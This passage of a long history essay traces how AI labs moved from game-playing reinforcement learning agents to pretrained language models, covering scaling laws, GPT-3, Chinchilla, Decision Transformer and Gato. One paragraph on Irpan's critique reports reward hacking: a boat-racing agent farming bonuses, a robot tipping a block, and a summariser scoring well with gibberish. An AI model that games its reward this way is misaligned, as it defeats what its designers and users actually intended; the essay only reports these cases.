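However, the method works only with goals that describe a result the agent might reach by accident and that a program can recognise, such as the position of a box. A lost chess game or an email that annoys a customer does not obviously achieve any other useful goal. Even on the robot, the team could at first train the lifting policy only by starting half the attempts from a recorded moment when the gripper already held the box. It later found that placing the target on the table some of the time also worked. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) left out the recorded starting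 point, and on that task hindsight replay alone always failed. The paper's own method, which added human demonstrations, did much better.

Abbeel's reply was a good answer to the complaint that rewards are too rare. But the method gets its extra rewards from what the agent observed, by treating an outcome as if it had been the goal. Self-supervised learning finds its labels in the data in a similar way, so the method also supports part of LeCun's argument.

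### Irpan's account of deep reinforcement learning in 2018

Alex Irpan, a robotics researcher at Google Brain who used reinforcement learning every day, wrote the period's most detailed criticism of the method, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018). When people asked him whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought he was right at least 70% of the time. He still believed the method could eventually work.

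**Sample cost.** He first listed how much experience the best systems needed:

| System | Experience needed | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow DQN (2017) | 18 million frames, about 83 hours of play | Median score at human level across 57 Atari games |
| Distributional DQN (2017) | 70 million frames | The same |
| DQN, *Nature* version (2015) | 200 million frames | Never reached that level |
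| DeepMind's simulated parkour runners (2017) | About 6,400 processor hours | Running and jumping over obstacles |

Most people pick up an Atari game within minutes, but they have years of experience of seeing, moving and playing, while the networks started from random parameters. Much of the gap therefore reflects the value of that prior experience. In his October 2019 slides, LeCun compared the same 83 hours with 15 minutes of human play, and also cited the 10,000 years of simulated practice behind OpenAI's robot hand that handled a Rubik's cube. He objected that a lab can speed up a simulator but not the real world.

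**Reward design.** Irpan's second complaint was that agents learn to maximize the reward as written, even when the designer wanted something else. In a boat-racing game, an agent earned more by repeatedly collecting bonus items than by finishing the race. In a block-stacking task, the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the robot learned to tip the block over instead of lifting it. Researchers at Salesforce trained a model to write summaries that scored well on an automatic measure of overlap with human summaries. It got the highest score but wrote gibberish, so they chose a different model. Irpan considered such reward hacking the exception. He thought agents more often settled early on a poor habit, as a simulated two-legged runner did when it learned to slide forward on its back.

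Reinforcement learning was unstable, so the same program with the same settings could succeed or fail by chance. Irpan trained an agent on Pendulum, a tiny problem in which a motor has to hold a pendulum upright. Three of his ten runs failed, although only the random starting numbers differed. In a published result he cited, about a quarter of the runs failed. Reproducing one algorithm took him six weeks instead of the two or three he had expected, even though its first author was available to answer questions. A lab has to run each experiment many times to tell whether a failure came from the idea or from chance, which multiplies an already high cost.

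**Poor transfer.** A policy often failed when its surroundings changed slightly. Irpan and colleagues trained an agent on a simple two-player game against a perfect opponent, and it did worse against a weaker one. In a laser-tag study from DeepMind, agents that had trained together played well, but agents from separate runs played badly with each other, although the runs differed only in their random numbers. Irpan contrasted this with image recognition, where a network trained on ImageNet was a good starting point for many other problems. Universe was an attempt to build an equivalent of ImageNet for reinforcement learning, but he had heard that it was "too difficult to solve, so not much got done".

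He found only two practical uses, both at Google: cutting the energy use of data centres and designing neural networks automatically. The successes he listed tended to share conditions such as nearly unlimited experience, an opponent that is a copy of the agent, and a reward that is hard to cheat.

Irpan chose his examples because they were failures, and he acknowledged that several were second-hand, so his essay can't show how often reinforcement learning fails. The Pendulum runs are stronger evidence because the problem is so simple. Two years later, Chen Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that new algorithms had dealt with most of Irpan's complaints, including sample cost and poor generalisation. Algorithms did improve, but OpenAI Five and the Rubik's cube hand, two of the most famous results of 2019, still relied on thousands of years of simulated experience.

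Irpan also suggested starting reinforcement learning from "a reasonable prior, instead of a random one", as AlphaGo had done. He wanted a similar prior for real-world tasks in general, although he thought it would be very hard to design. He put his hopes in metalearning, which trains a system across many tasks so that it learns new ones faster.

### Two later explanations of why the early agents failed

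Andrej Karpathy led the work on web-page agents within Universe. In October 2025 he told Patel that the years of training agents on games had been "a misstep" that the early OpenAI shared. He had always doubted that games would lead to general AI, and wanted an agent that could do the work of, say, an accountant. But he thought his own project was also a mistake because it came far too early. Its agents began by clicking at random, and rewards were too sparse for them to learn. Labs now train computer-using agents on top of language models, and in his view they have to "get the representations first". Representations are the features a network computes from its input, such as the recognition that a grey rectangle marked "Submit" is a button that sends a form.

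Karpathy's later view is consistent with an earlier comment of his that seems to contradict it. While at OpenAI, he wrote on Hacker News, in a passage that Irpan quoted, that reinforcement learning was held back by a lack of supervision, "not by a lack of a powerful representation". That comment was about network design. A better architecture doesn't help if it is trained only on a few bits of reward. Pretraining gives the same architecture a much richer signal, so the network already has useful representations when the rewards start. On this reading, Karpathy's later view is close to LeCun's, with text as the sponge of the cake.

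Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, made a more general version of the argument in *The Second Half* in April 2025. He divided reinforcement learning into algorithms, environments and priors. Researchers had spent decades on algorithms, and OpenAI used Gym and Universe to work on environments, planning to turn the whole digital world into a game and then solve it. The plan led to work on Dota and robotic hands but never came close to solving computer use or web navigation. Yao argued that it lacked the right prior, which came from language pretraining, a method unrelated to reinforcement learning. He concluded that researchers had prioritized the three parts in the wrong order.

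Both men were explaining a failure after something else had worked, and hindsight can make such explanations too tidy. The best evidence from the time is that agents solved some browser tasks by copying people after trial and error had struggled. Yao's own research complicates the story. In 2019, he trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to play text adventure games, in which the player types commands such as "open chest 3 with key 1". GPT-2 had a language prior, yet needed millions of steps of reinforcement learning to improve at a single game, and what it learned did not carry over to new ones.

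Yao's explanation was that his agent could only choose commands, while a person can also stop to think that the dungeon is dangerous and that a weapon may be in a locked chest. Letting an agent write out such thoughts should make learning harder, because it adds infinitely many actions that change nothing in the game. He compared this to adding infinitely many empty boxes to a choice between two, one of which holds a million dollars. An agent learning from scratch would be unlikely to find useful thoughts, but a model pretrained on a great deal of human reasoning is more likely to produce them. He also thought that language pretraining had prepared models better for conversation than for controlling computers or playing video games, which are less like internet text.

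## How language models and scaling laws won over the labs, 2017–2022

Four months after launching Universe, OpenAI published a small experiment, with no agent or reward, in which a network learned about opinions by predicting the next character in product reviews. Over the next five years, this line of research came to account for most of OpenAI's visible work, and by the end of 2021 DeepMind had also built a very large language model.

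### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, in 82 million Amazon reviews. Training took a month on four GPUs. As the network read each review, it kept a running summary in 4,096 numbers, called units. Training used no labels showing which reviews were favourable.

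The team then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on those units to judge whether film reviews were positive. It scored 91.8% on a standard test, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, where the previous best was 90.2%, from a combination of 30 models. The classifier needed only a few hundred labelled sentences to beat that score.

Among the units the classifier relied on, the researchers found one that tracked sentiment almost by itself. On IMDB film reviews, a cut-off on that unit alone gave 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. Fixing the unit at its positive extreme made the network write praise ("Best hammock ever!"), and fixing it at its negative extreme made the network write mostly complaints.

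The new finding was that predicting the next character, without labels, could produce a feature that people recognise and can use. The test favoured the model, though, because the team had chosen Amazon reviews as training text to resemble the film reviews. On Yelp reviews of businesses, accuracy rose by little more than one point as the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold, and an older method that counts short word sequences did slightly better. Radford and colleagues thought one cause was that a model trained only on product reviews had learned little about hospitality or location, which implied that a more general model would need more varied text.

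### GPT-1 and GPT-2

OpenAI took that step in June 2018, the same month OpenAI Five beat its first amateur and semi-professional teams. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* described the model now known as GPT-1, which Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues pretrained on more than 7,000 unpublished books. The model used the Transformer, a 2017 network design in which each token can draw directly on any earlier token in view. Other researchers had pretrained and then fine-tuned language models as early as 2015, but for a narrower range of tasks and with networks that were poor at using distant text.

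Radford and colleagues used one network, GPT-1, for many tasks by changing the format of the input, whereas the usual practice was to design a network for each task. To test whether one sentence implies another, they joined the two sentences into a single text with a separator between them, added one small output layer, and trained briefly on labelled examples. GPT-1 set new records on 9 of 12 tasks. It chose the right ending for a short story 86.5% of the time, against a previous best of 77.6%. It did worse than an earlier system on a sentence-implication test with only 2,490 examples, so it still needed a reasonable number of labels. Each additional pretrained layer that the team copied into the new network improved results, by up to 9 points in total on one test.

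Later the same year, Google released BERT, which learned by filling in hidden words, a method LeCun had listed as one of several examples. According to the textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), BERT's success started a "gold rush" towards ever larger language models.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, two months before OpenAI Five beat the Dota world champions. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, about 15 times as many as GPT-1, and learned from 40 gigabytes of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-1 but did not fine-tune GPT-2. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) justifies this by arguing that a system needs to train on hundreds or thousands of tasks to learn to handle new ones, and that people would struggle to build that many datasets by hand. The web already contains questions with answers, translations and summaries,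 so a model that predicts web text well has to learn something about each.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that GPT-2 could answer questions, translate and summarise without training for any of these tasks, and described its reading comprehension as "rudimentary". GPT-2 answered only 4% of questions correctly on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. But a single network could attempt all these tasks, whereas DQN had needed a separate network for each Atari game. OpenAI withheld the full model for fear of misuse and released a much smaller one.

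### The scaling laws

By the end of 2019 researchers knew that bigger language models tended to be better. They did not know by how much, or whether the gains would stop. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, answered with measurements on models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts performance from compute, data or model size. A 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues had already found such regularities, as *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) notes, but the OpenAI team measured them for Transformers over a far wider range. They fitted three formulas for the pretraining loss L:

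$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the compute. N꜀, D꜀ and C꜀ are fitted constants. Each formula applies when the other two quantities do not limit the model's performance, and the third also assumes the lab divides its compute well between model size and data.

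Ten times the compute reduces the loss by 11%, because 10^−0.05 is 0.89. The team's value for C꜀, 310 million petaflop/s-days, gives the predictions below. The last column, e^−L, is the probability the model typically gives the correct next token.

| Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7.0% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9.4% |
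| 100 | 2.11 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 18.7% |

The loss falls steadily but slowly as compute grows, and halving it takes about a million times as much compute. Even so, small gains per token add up over a passage. Going from 10 to 100 petaflop/s-days lowers the loss by about 0.37 bits per token, which makes the real text of a 650-token page about 2²⁴⁰ times more probable under the model.

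Kaplan and colleagues also found that changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly. Models that did better on the training text also did better on books and Wikipedia, which they had not trained on. These findings removed much of the guesswork for a lab deciding what to fund, because it could spend on size instead of searching for a cleverer design.

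Predictability mattered more than the size of the returns. A lab can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it needs to know roughly what it will get. With a scaling law, it can train a series of small models, fit a line and predict the loss of a model trained with a hundred times more compute. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that repeating a run with different random numbers changed the loss by about 0.02, roughly a tenth of the gain from ten times the compute. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, three of Irpan's ten runs on the tiny Pendulum problem had failed by chance alone. A research director could hardly promise a board a particular improvement from ten times more compute in that field. Comparable formulas for agents came later. The *‘RL scaling’ directory*, a reading list on the website of the independent writer Gwern Branwen, includes a 2021 study of scaling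 in board games and a 2023 study of scaling in single agents.

The formulas had two weaknesses. A power law of this form falls towards zero, but nobody can predict text perfectly, so the curve must flatten somewhere. For this reason, and because the slopes vary from one setting to another, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local fits. The formulas also predicted a model's loss, not its abilities. They could not show whether a loss of 1.8 would be enough to answer questions or do arithmetic, so someone had to build the model to find out.

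### GPT-3

OpenAI built GPT-3 within months of the scaling analysis by Kaplan and colleagues. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented the model in May 2020, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Brown, Mann and colleagues wrote that they had trained larger models on fewer tokens than was typical because of the scaling analysis. Labs' own papers rarely link an experiment to a spending decision this directly. Training GPT-3 took about 3,650 petaflop/s-days by the approximation Kaplan and colleagues used (six operations per parameter per token), nearly five times the 770 for OpenAI Five.

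The experiment tested whether a model could learn a task from its prompt. Few-shot prompts typically gave 10 to 100 solved examples, such as English words with their French translations, followed by a new case. One-shot prompts gave a single example, and zero-shot prompts gave only an instruction. The model's parameters never changed, so any learning happened while it read the prompt. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

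| Test | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, one-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (quiz questions, no lookup) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 60.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| HellaSwag (most sensible continuation) | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 85.6 |
| StoryCloze (right ending to a story) | 83.2 | 84.7 | 87.7 | 91.8 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |

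Most of the best earlier systems had trained on thousands of examples of the test, so coming close from a prompt was already a new result. Larger models also gained more from examples in the prompt. On LAMBADA, solved examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points and raised GPT-3's by 10. Other researchers had taken a 1.5-point gain on this test from doubling model size as a sign that scaling was running out, and GPT-3's result was direct evidence against that view. The loss kept following the power law for two more orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight departure.

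However, GPT-3 did little better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, or whether one sentence implied another. It also had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. Its training text included some of the test material because a bug had kept the team from removing all of it. Retraining cost too much, so they compared scores with and without the suspect questions. Most scores barely moved, and they marked two tests with an asterisk. They left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its prompts or recognised tasks it had met in training.

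Like the game agents, GPT-3 needed far more experience than a person gets. An American child hears about 6 million words a year, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning*. At that rate, hearing GPT-3's training text would take about 35,000 years, close to the 45,000 years of Dota that OpenAI Five had played. But people had already written the text, which covered thousands of subjects, while OpenAI had to generate every Dota game.

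*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reported on a discussion of GPT-3 whose participants found it remarkable that scale alone had produced the model's abilities. Several expected larger models to keep improving. Brown and colleagues, whose GPT-3 paper did most to establish pretraining, were more cautious about the method. They noted that the pretraining loss weights every token equally, whether or not it matters, and that useful assistants may need to pursue goals instead of making predictions. They concluded that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits", and suggested learning the objective from people, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, or adding images.

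### OpenAI closes its robotics team

In October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI disbanded the robotics team that had built a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's cube. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the team, first mentioned this publicly in July 2021, in the Weights & Biases podcast episode *What could make AI conscious?*

Zaremba's main reason for disbanding OpenAI's robotics team was a lack of data. VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* quotes him as saying that OpenAI could make "gigantic progress whenever we have access to data", and that robotics lacked it while many other fields had plenty. *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021) reported a second reason. The team had expected to go very far with "self-generated data and reinforcement learning", but Zaremba had come to think that the plan lacked some components of general AI.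 Analytics Drift reported that he still believed in the team's approach and would probably have continued it at a robotics company, and that OpenAI would focus on reinforcement learning from human feedback.

In the interview passage that gwern transcribed, Zaremba recalled that before the Dota project some people at OpenAI had called reinforcement learning a possible dead end, and others doubted existing algorithms had any chance at the game. The surprise, he said, was that "methods that already exist, with appropriate scale work extremely well". He said OpenAI learned from Dota that scale works and then applied the lesson where data was easiest to get, not that reinforcement learning had failed. This is one founder's recollection, but it fits what OpenAI wrote about scale at the time of the 2019 Dota matches.

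### "The Bitter Lesson" and "Reward is enough"

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, published a short essay, "The Bitter Lesson", in March 2019, a month after the GPT-2 announcement. He argued that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He recommended two general methods, search and learning.

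Researchers on both sides read Sutton's essay as support for their approach. Language-model researchers saw GPT-3 as an ideal example, since OpenAI had taken a generic network, left out the grammar rules and parsers of earlier systems, and added compute. Reinforcement learning researchers could point out that GPT-3 was trained on human knowledge, in the form of text people had written. They preferred the example of AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed its predecessors without training on human games. Both readings are fair, because the essay argues against knowledge that researchers design into a system but does not settle whether training text counts as such knowledge. Sutton later sided with the reinforcement learning researchers.

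"Reward is enough" (2021), by Sutton and DeepMind's David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, hypothesised that perception, language, social skill and general intelligence can all arise from an agent maximising reward in a sufficiently rich environment. A squirrel trying to avoid hunger, for example, needs to recognise nuts, climb, remember where it hid food and deal with rivals. Because these abilities all serve the same goal, a designer would not have to build each one separately.

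"Reward Is Enough" proposed a hypothesis and reported no new experiment. Its best support was AlphaZero, which developed opening and endgame knowledge from wins and losses alone. An agent could in principle learn language by pursuing reward, but when rewards are sparse it might need an impossible number of attempts. Evolution produced language, but it had an immense amount of time. A lab could accept the hypothesis and still pretrain on text first.

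### Gopher, Chinchilla and the shortage of text

DeepMind kept working on agents, publishing the Atari-playing Agent57 in 2020 and a study of agents trained across many simulated 3D games in 2021. In December 2021 it also published Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher scored 60.0% on MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 academic subjects, where GPT-3 had scored 43.9%. By early 2022 several organisations had built large language models, and most had followed GPT-3 in how much text they used for training.

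| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion |
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion |

The first five rows follow the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who had found that a lab with more compute should spend nearly all of it on a bigger model. Three months after Gopher, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this advice was wrong. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their losses:

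$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad C \approx 6ND$$

E is the loss a perfect predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for a network of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited training data. With compute C fixed, doubling the parameters halves the number of training tokens. The loss is lowest when a 1% increase in parameters would reduce it by as much as a 1% increase in tokens. The best model size is therefore proportional to C raised to β/(α+β), and the best number of tokens is proportional to C raised to α/(α+β). The fitted exponents were 0.46 and 0.54. Two other methods, which did not use the formula, gave almost exactly one half for each. Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.73 and 0.27.

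| Increase in compute | Kaplan: parameters | Kaplan: tokens | Chinchilla: parameters | Chinchilla: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | ×5.4 | ×1.9 | ×3.2 | ×3.2 |
| 100 times | ×29 | ×3.5 | ×10 | ×10 |
| 1,000 times | ×155 | ×6.5 | ×32 | ×32 |

Hoffmann and colleagues traced the disagreement mainly to the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the parameters. Labs usually lower it gradually so that the network settles by the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model, and estimated the results of shorter training from the middle of those runs, before the network had settled. This made short runs look worse than they were, so at small computing budgets the best choice seemed to be a tiny model trained on a lot of text. As a result, the amount of text seemed hardly to need to grow with the budget. Most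 of the Kaplan group's models were also much smaller than DeepMind's.

To test the new rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, 7.6 points above Gopher, and beat it in 51 of the 57 subjects. Competitive forecasters had expected the best model to reach 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla also needed less compute to run because it had fewer parameters. The comparison is imperfect because it rests on two large runs, and the team also changed the optimiser and slightly altered the mix of text. But DeepMind had predicted the result from the 400 smaller runs, which makes it much stronger evidence than a single surprising score.

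Text had seemed plentiful in 2020, when GPT-3 finished training after using only 44% of its largest source, a filtered copy of the public web archive Common Crawl. Under the scaling rule that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, a model of GPT-3's size needed about 4 trillion tokens, eight times as much as OpenAI had gathered for it, and a model with a trillion parameters needed about 21 trillion. Ten times more compute now called for about three times more text, and Hoffmann and colleagues expected extra text to help only if it was of high quality. Labs could buy more chips, but the supply of text on the web was limited. Later forecasts that usable text would run out were based on this arithmetic.

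Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which became a popular rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. A lab that expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained on far more text, because it is cheaper to run.

### What moved the labs

New results did the most to change the labs' direction, and predictable results mattered more than spectacular ones. The clearest evidence comes from OpenAI, which in 2019 had both OpenAI Five, a world-class Dota system, and GPT-2, which could barely answer a trivia question. It measured the scaling laws, designed GPT-3 around them, trained it with nearly five times the compute used for OpenAI Five, and closed its robotics team the same year. DeepMind's timeline supports the same conclusion. Gopher came 19 months after GPT-3 had shown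 what large language models could do, while DeepMind's leading researchers were still arguing for reward-based learning.

Commercial use came too late to explain why the labs chose language models. OpenAI first sold access to GPT-3 in June 2020, after training it, and DeepMind had no comparable product when it built Gopher. Investment did affect the pace. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, before the scaling laws paper, and supplied the cluster that trained GPT-3. As a cloud provider, Microsoft had its own reasons to favour work that turned more computing power into better products, and OpenAI needed the capital whichever method it chose.

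Failed game agents explain less of the labs' shift to language models than people usually claim. Universe failed, and OpenAI had abandoned it before GPT-1 appeared. But OpenAI's most expensive game project, a Dota agent, beat the world champions, and Zaremba remembered it as proof that scaled-up reinforcement learning worked. The disappointment was that success in one game did not carry over to others. A Dota agent was no help with StarCraft, while a larger language model improved on dozens of tests at once, so a lab could build on its gains from one project to the next.

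This ranking is a judgement based on published papers, dates and a few interviews, made without access to the labs' internal budgets. The scaling laws are the best evidence because OpenAI published them before the GPT-3 paper, which cites them as a reason for the model's design.

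## Pretrained models that act: Decision Transformer, SayCan, Gato and VPT, 2021–2022

OpenAI closed its robotics team mainly for lack of data, and anyone who wanted to pretrain an agent faced the same shortage. The web contains trillions of words to predict, but far fewer records of which key a person pressed, or how they moved an arm, at each moment. Between June 2021 and June 2022, four research teams applied pretraining to acting anyway. Two trained models to copy the recorded play of other agents. Google's robotics team used a language model's knowledge of everyday tasks, and OpenAI inferred the missing key presses in 70,000 hours of video.

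### Generating actions for a requested score

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) treated past play as a sequence to predict, much like text. The team came from Berkeley, Facebook and Google, and included Pieter Abbeel, who in 2017 had shown the picture of a cake covered in cherries.

Decision Transformer addressed offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded rollouts and can't make new attempts. Q-learning, the method behind DQN, works poorly here. Its training target includes the highest estimate among the next possible actions. If the network overrates an action that never appears in the records, the agent can't correct the estimate by trying the action, and the error spreads to earlier steps. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), the strongest of the older offline methods, counters this by deliberately keeping its estimates low.

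Decision Transformer avoids estimating values altogether:

1. For each step of each recorded rollout, a program adds up the rewards from that step to the end. This total is the return-to-go. A rollout with rewards of 0, 2, 0 and 1 has returns-to-go of 3, 3, 1 and 1.
2. The program lays out the rollout as one sequence of returns-to-go, states and actions.
3. A network with the GPT design learns to predict each action from the steps before it (the last 30 in most of the Atari tests).
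4. To play, a person enters the return they want and the network generates an action. After each step, the program subtracts the reward earned from the amount requested.

In symbols, the return-to-go at step t is

$$g_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

where r is the reward at each step and T is the last step of the rollout. The network sees both good and bad play and learns which actions go with which results, so a request for a high return should produce good play.

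The main tests used simulated walking robots and three kinds of recorded play. The first came from a middling policy that scored about a third as well as an expert. The second was everything an agent had stored while learning to reach that level, and the third mixed middling and expert play equally. The table averages the published scores over three robots, on a scale where an expert scores 100.

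| Recorded play | Decision Transformer | CQL | Copying all of it | Copying the best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling and expert, mixed | 100.8 | 90.7 | 58.7 | – |
| Middling | 61.4 | 60.5 | 61.4 | 62.5 |
| An agent's record of learning | 62.0 | 40.5 | 22.9 | 60.6 |

Decision Transformer matched or beat CQL on all three kinds of data. Results were more mixed on Atari, where the training data was 500,000 of the 50 million moves a DQN agent had made while learning. On a scale where 100 is a professional player's score, Decision Transformer scored 268 on Breakout and CQL scored 211, though Decision Transformer's three runs varied widely. The two were close on Pong and Seaquest, but on Q\*bert CQL scored 104 and Decision Transformer 15.

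Decision Transformer had its clearest advantage when rewards were sparse. In one puzzle, an agent has to pick up a key in the first room, cross an empty second room, and open a door in the third, where it earns its only reward. Chen and colleagues trained both Decision Transformer and CQL on 10,000 random walks. Decision Transformer succeeded in 94.6% of attempts and CQL in 13.3%, compared with about 3% for random play. CQL has to pass credit for the key backwards one step at a time, whereas a Transformer can connect the key and the door directly.

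However, the last column of the table suggests a simpler explanation for much of this. Chen and colleagues also tried copying only the best 10% of the recorded play. Across the eight robot datasets where they compared the two methods, copying averaged 56.7 and Decision Transformer 56.1. On the key puzzle, copying only the successful walks reached 95.1%. So on these tasks Decision Transformer did about as well as copying the best of the data. But filtering the data this way requires trying several percentages in the environment to find the right one, and it wastes data when there is little of it. On Pong, copying the best 10% scored 2.5 and Decision Transformer 106.

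Decision Transformer struggles to do better than its data because it has no reliable way to combine parts of different rollouts, an ability called trajectory stitching. Suppose the data contains three trips through a building. One goes from room S through room M to a dead end and earns 0. Another goes from S through room N and earns 3. The third starts in room T, passes through M and earns 10. Q-learning can find the best plan from S, which is to go to M and then continue as in the third trip. Leaving M the right way is worth 10, so with a discount factor of 0.99, going from S to M is worth 9.9, while going to N is worth about 3. In Decision Transformer's training data, trips from S earn only 0 or 3. If a person requests a return of 3, it goes through N. If they request 10, it has to extrapolate.

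Chen and colleagues did find that the model could sometimes outperform its training data. In Seaquest, when given a target score higher than any in the records, it sometimes reached a new high, though even its best scores were only about 2.5% of a professional player's. In a toy problem, they trained the model on random walks through a graph and had it generate the highest return it could at every node. It found the shortest paths because it could switch to a better recorded route partway through.

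Luck causes another problem. If one lottery ticket in a thousand wins, the records contain a high return after a ticket purchase, so a model asked for a high return will buy tickets. Chen and colleagues suggested conditioning on a range of possible returns in such settings. They did no reinforcement learning after this training, but *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) describes a 2022 extension in which Zheng and colleagues added some randomness to the policy so that it could explore and keep learning from new attempts.

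### One network for hundreds of tasks

DeepMind had trained a separate network for each Atari game in 2013 and for each board game in 2017. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) presented Gato, a DeepMind network that used the same 1.2 billion parameters to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

The Gato team turned all its data into tokens. It split text into pieces of words and images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and represented each button press as a whole number. It scaled continuous quantities, such as the torque on a robot's joint, to between −1 and 1 and sorted them into 1,024 bins. Each moment of play became a few observation tokens followed by a few action tokens. The team trained a Transformer on these sequences with the usual pretraining loss, but counted only the text and action tokens, so Gato did not learn to predict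 the next screen.

Many tasks look alike, so Gato's input also has to identify the task. DeepMind began a quarter of the training sequences with part of another rollout of the same task. In the tests, it gave Gato a successful demonstration first.

Almost all of Gato's data on acting came from specialist agents trained in each simulated environment, mostly by reinforcement learning. DeepMind recorded their play as they trained and kept the episodes that earned at least 80% of the specialist's best sustained score. These records, plus some from robots, made up about 85% of what Gato saw in training, and the rest was text and images. Gato therefore reversed AlphaGo's order, with reinforcement learning first and imitation second.

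Reed and colleagues scored each simulated task on a scale from 0 for random play to 100 for the specialist, and ran Gato 50 times on each. It scored above 50 on more than 450 of 604 tasks. On Atari, it reached the average human score in 23 of 51 games. A network of the same size trained only on Atari did so in 44, so training one small network on every domain made it considerably worse at Atari. Reed and colleagues had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time, and they expected a larger version to do better. When they compared three sizes, the larger networks scored higher on the training tasks.

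A specialist already existed for each of these tasks, so the score shows that one network can hold hundreds of skills. It does not show that the skills help with anything new. To test that, the team held back four tasks, trained a version with 364 million parameters on different mixtures of data, and then fine-tuned it on a small number of demonstrations of each task:

- When the task was swinging up a pole on a cart, training on all the data worked best. Text and images alone were no help.
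- A robot-arm assembly task gave a similar result, except that pretraining on only text and images did worse than no pretraining.
- For collecting apples in a 3D maze, data from other tasks in the same mazes was enough to come close to the maximum score. Text and images also helped, perhaps because the mazes look fairly natural.
- On the Atari game Boxing, a network with random parameters seemed to do better than any pretrained one.

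So skills transferred mainly between tasks in the same family. The best result also came on a task similar to one in Gato's training data. All its robot data showed the arm stacking a red block on a blue one. After training on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, whereas a network trained only on those demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts.

Unlike GPT-3, Gato could not pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Its context held 1,024 tokens and one screen could take more than 100, so often only a few moments of a demonstration fit. In early tests on new environments, Gato did not do significantly better with a demonstration than with no prompt. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a review of the field, concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from sharing one network. *RoboCat* (2023), the paper on a later robot agent,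 described Gato's skill at handling objects as limited.

Gato's method is also limited by its supply of data, because a lab that needs a specialist agent to produce the data for a task has to solve that task before it can teach it to the general network. Some later teams started from a model that had already learned a lot about the world. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) fine-tuned a pretrained model of text and images on recorded actions. In one simulated object-picking task, its agent succeeded 83% of the time in scenes that were not in its training data.

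### Combining a language model with a robot's skills

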